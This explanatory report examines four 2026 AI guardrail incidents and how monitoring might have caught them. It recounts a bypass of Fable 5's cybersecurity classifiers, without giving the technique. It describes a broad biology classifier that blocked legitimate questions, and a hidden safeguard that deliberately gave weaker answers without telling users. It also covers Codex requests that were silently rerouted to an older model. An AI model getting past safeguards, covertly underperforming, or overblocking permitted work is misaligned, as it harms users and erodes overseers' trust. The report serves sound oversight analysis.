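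Anthropic classes the Amazon finding as minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported answers gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have made the model do, because the tests covered only the vulnerabilities in the report. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that the bypass was harmless, although it says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

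Under Anthropic's policy, the classifiers should have blocked the requests, so the bypass was a miss, though it may not count as one if judged by harm.

Seeded tests drawn from the safety margin might have revealed the weakness sooner, though this is an inference and Anthropic does not describe such tests. Suppose the classifier's scores are normally distributed, with requests in the margin averaging one standard deviation above the threshold and plainly harmful ones averaging three. In 200 tests of each kind, the classifier misses about 32 margin requests and usually no plainly harmful ones. If a new way of phrasing requests lowers all scores by half a standard deviation, it misses about 62 margin requests but only about one plainly harmful one. The operator would see the change clearly in the margin tests but probably not in the plainly harmful ones.

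But these tests would have helped only if someone had already found phrasing similar to what the Amazon researchers used and included it. The block rate would not have helped, because requests from a few researchers don't visibly change it.

Anthropic responded mostly by making it easier for outsiders to find and report bypasses. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised designated government partners earlier access to some new models and their safeguards so they could test both before release.

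With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four criteria:

- How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- How many different kinds of attack it works for.
- How little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack.
- How easily other people can get hold of it.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first. A scale like this could help a company prioritize reports, but someone still has to find and report the jailbreak.

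### A biology classifier that blocked almost everything

Anthropic knew about Fable 5's largest group of false blocks before it released the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its own assessments showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. When the biology classifier detected such a question, a less capable model answered it, even if the person was asking about their lab results or a biology lesson. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

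Anthropic announced a narrower classifier on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. Because of the suspension, Fable 5 had been available for only about 40 of those days. To narrow the classifier, the company took these steps:

1. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that describe what to block and what to allow, and spelled out harmless uses in more detail.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments.
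3. It produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and those that could serve either research or weapons.

In Anthropic's testing, the new classifier reduced the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. It still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

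The 85% reduction covers all interventions, right and wrong, so it has the same weakness as a block rate. Suppose the old classifier intervened 1,000 times, 900 times on harmless questions and 100 times on dangerous ones. An 85% reduction leaves 150 interventions. If the new classifier still catches all 100 dangerous questions, it wrongly blocks only 50 harmless ones. But the 150 could also be 80 harmless questions and 70 dangerous ones, in which case the new classifier misses 30 dangerous questions that the old one caught. Anthropic's check in the fourth step is meant to rule this out, but the company gives no detection rate for either version.

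Anthropic had caused the problem on purpose, so no monitor could have revealed it sooner. A monitor could have shown which harmless questions the classifier blocked most often, and perhaps helped Anthropic decide what to fix first, though this is also an inference. False blocks are much easier to study than misses because they are all among the blocked requests. If 90% of the interventions were on harmless questions, labelling a random sample of 300 would be enough to estimate that share to within about 3.4 percentage points. Building a classifier that could tell harmless questions from harmful ones took longer.

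### A safeguard that users could not see

At launch, a third safeguard in Fable 5 targeted requests about developing advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. The system gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user, rather than refusing or passing the request to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the criticism began within hours of the release. People had learned of the safeguard from a paragraph in the model's system card, a 319-page document describing Anthropic's safety testing, and not from the model's answers. About a day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

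*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement on why it hid the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that this takes time to get right. It said that hiding the safeguard allowed it to be narrower, so the company could release the model quickly "with very few false positives". After the change, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests and users would see a notice each time. Developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

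This argument has some force, because an attacker who is refused learns that the attempt failed and can try something else, but one who gets a poor answer may not realise that a guardrail was involved. According to Goldman, Anthropic also warned that users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

But hiding the safeguard also made it very hard for anyone outside Anthropic to check the claim about false positives. Users can see and report a guardrail's refusal of a harmless request, but if it weakens the answer instead, they may blame the model or the wording of the question. Outside audits have the same problem. Dai and colleagues, for example, measured false blocks by counting refusals and changed text, a method that would miss an answer that was only worse than usual.

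If the system displays a notice when the safeguard limits the model, an auditor can detect this with one request. Without a notice, the auditor would have to compare the quality of many answers. Suppose the model normally solves 80% of a set of programming tasks but only 60% when the safeguard limits it. The auditor would need about 80 affected tasks and 80 unaffected ones of equal difficulty to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, and would also have to guess in advance which tasks the safeguard affects.

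Anthropic was in a better position because it could identify the flagged requests in its own system. It could have taken a random sample of them, generated answers with and without the safeguard, and asked reviewers whether each request was about developing advanced models. This would have measured false positives without telling users anything, but Anthropic has not said whether it did so. Monitoring would not have settled the main complaint, because the critics objected to what Anthropic intended the safeguard to do. The company could have learned of that objection earlier only by asking users.

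### Codex users moved to an older model

Four months earlier, some Codex users had also received weaker answers without a notice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, introduced a new model for long programming tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level that requires extra safeguards. One safeguard was a set of classifiers that checked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model less capable in cybersecurity.

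In *Ask HN* (2026), posted on the discussion site Hacker News on 12 February, a Codex subscriber reports that GPT-5.3-Codex worked normally in the morning but became much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The user turned on detailed logging, and the log listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had produced the answer. The user asked whether others had noticed the same problem. According to a later comment in the thread, the rerouting returned even though the user had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

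The log is strong evidence that OpenAI rerouted the request, but it doesn't prove that the rerouting was a mistake, because the post doesn't describe what the user was working on. A participant in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, likewise complained that "false triggers about cybersecurity" were locking people out of the model. Neither post shows how many users this affected.

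OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page in the Codex documentation, acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but the page gives no number. It also doesn't say how long any wrongful rerouting lasted, or whether the wrongful cases came from a classifier threshold that was too low or from a software fault.

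At first, only an early test version of Codex's command-line program notified users of the rerouting. OpenAI said the other versions would do so within days. In the meantime, users could find the name of the responding model by checking their logs. Slower answers were not a reliable sign of rerouting, since a busy server could also cause them. One user in the forum thread complained that GPT-5.3-Codex itself seemed about three times slower than its predecessor.

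Even a small share of traffic could seriously affect some users, because OpenAI mostly applied these checks to whole accounts rather than individual requests. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one request in 10,000, and a programmer sends 200 requests a day. Over 30 days, the programmer has about a 45% chance of at least one wrong flag. If one flag were enough to reroute the account, all later requests would go to the older model. OpenAI may require more than one flag, but the example shows why it matters whether a company counts false blocks by request or by account.

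According to the documentation, users could verify their identity to regain access and report mistakes with a feedback command. OpenAI also planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases, which would limit the effect of a wrong flag to a single request.

OpenAI could probably have noticed a jump in false blocks by keeping an hourly count of accounts rerouted for the first time, and reading some of the flagged requests whenever the count rose sharply. This is an inference, since OpenAI doesn't say what it was counting. Seeded tests would have been less reliable, because a test account that sends the same harmless tasks every hour might never trigger a check that depends on the account's history.

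Customers can run a simpler check themselves by having their software compare the model name they requested with the one in the response and raise an alarm when they differ. This takes almost no computing power and would have revealed the rerouting on the first affected request. It works only if the provider reports the name correctly, and it would not have detected Fable 5's hidden safeguard, because the same model gave the weaker answer in that case.

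OpenAI now tells users more about its automated checks. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra check may delay or withhold an answer, and that a notice about the check does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. The notice shows that a guardrail has acted, but users often need to know why. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asks the company to name the request that triggered a warning, the policy involved and the behaviour detected. Without this information, a user with dozens of recent requests can't tell which one to report as a false block.

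### Who noticed, and which failures stay hidden

Outsiders brought three of the four problems to public attention, and each time they relied on something other than the guardrail's block rate.

| Incident | Who detected it | How they noticed | Time | Monitor that might have helped (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | Amazon researchers | They tested the safeguards | The government acted 3 days after release; the model returned 19 days later | Seeded tests from the safety margin, with new kinds of phrasing |
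| Fable 5's broad biology classifier | Anthropic, in advance | It had chosen to block nearly all biology questions | 59 days from launch to the narrower version | Labelled sample of blocked questions, to set priorities |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | Readers of the system card | Anthropic had disclosed it there | Hours to notice, about a day to reverse the policy | Comparison of answers with and without the safeguard |
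| Codex rerouting | Users | Slower answers, then the model name in a log | Within a day for one user; total duration unknown | Hourly count of newly rerouted accounts |

Publicly known incidents probably overrepresent false blocks and failures noticed within days, because a programmer who loses access to a model has good reason to complain in public, while someone who gets a harmful answer past a guardrail usually has a reason to keep quiet. The Amazon bypass became known because the people who found it reported it.

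Suppose that in one year guardrails wrongly block 50 harmless requests and let 50 harmful ones through. If 40% of the false blocks but only 4% of the misses become public, the public record contains 20 false blocks and 2 misses. Anyone who relied on that record would think false blocks were ten times as common as misses, although the two were equally common.

Published detection times are also skewed toward short ones, because a failure that nobody has noticed after a year does not appear in any list. Detection can also depend heavily on what the operator discloses. If Anthropic had left the paragraph about the hidden safeguard out of the system card, users might have taken months to work out why some answers were poor, or never have found out.

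Companies also have more reason to publish a problem once they have fixed it. Anthropic discussed the broad biology classifier in detail when it could announce an 85% reduction. An operator who discovers that a filter has been disconnected for a month can reconnect it without users knowing.

None of the four incidents involved a disconnected guardrail like those Liao found through developers' published repairs. Outsiders cannot see such repairs for a company's private system, and users who were getting the answers they wanted would not complain about the fault.
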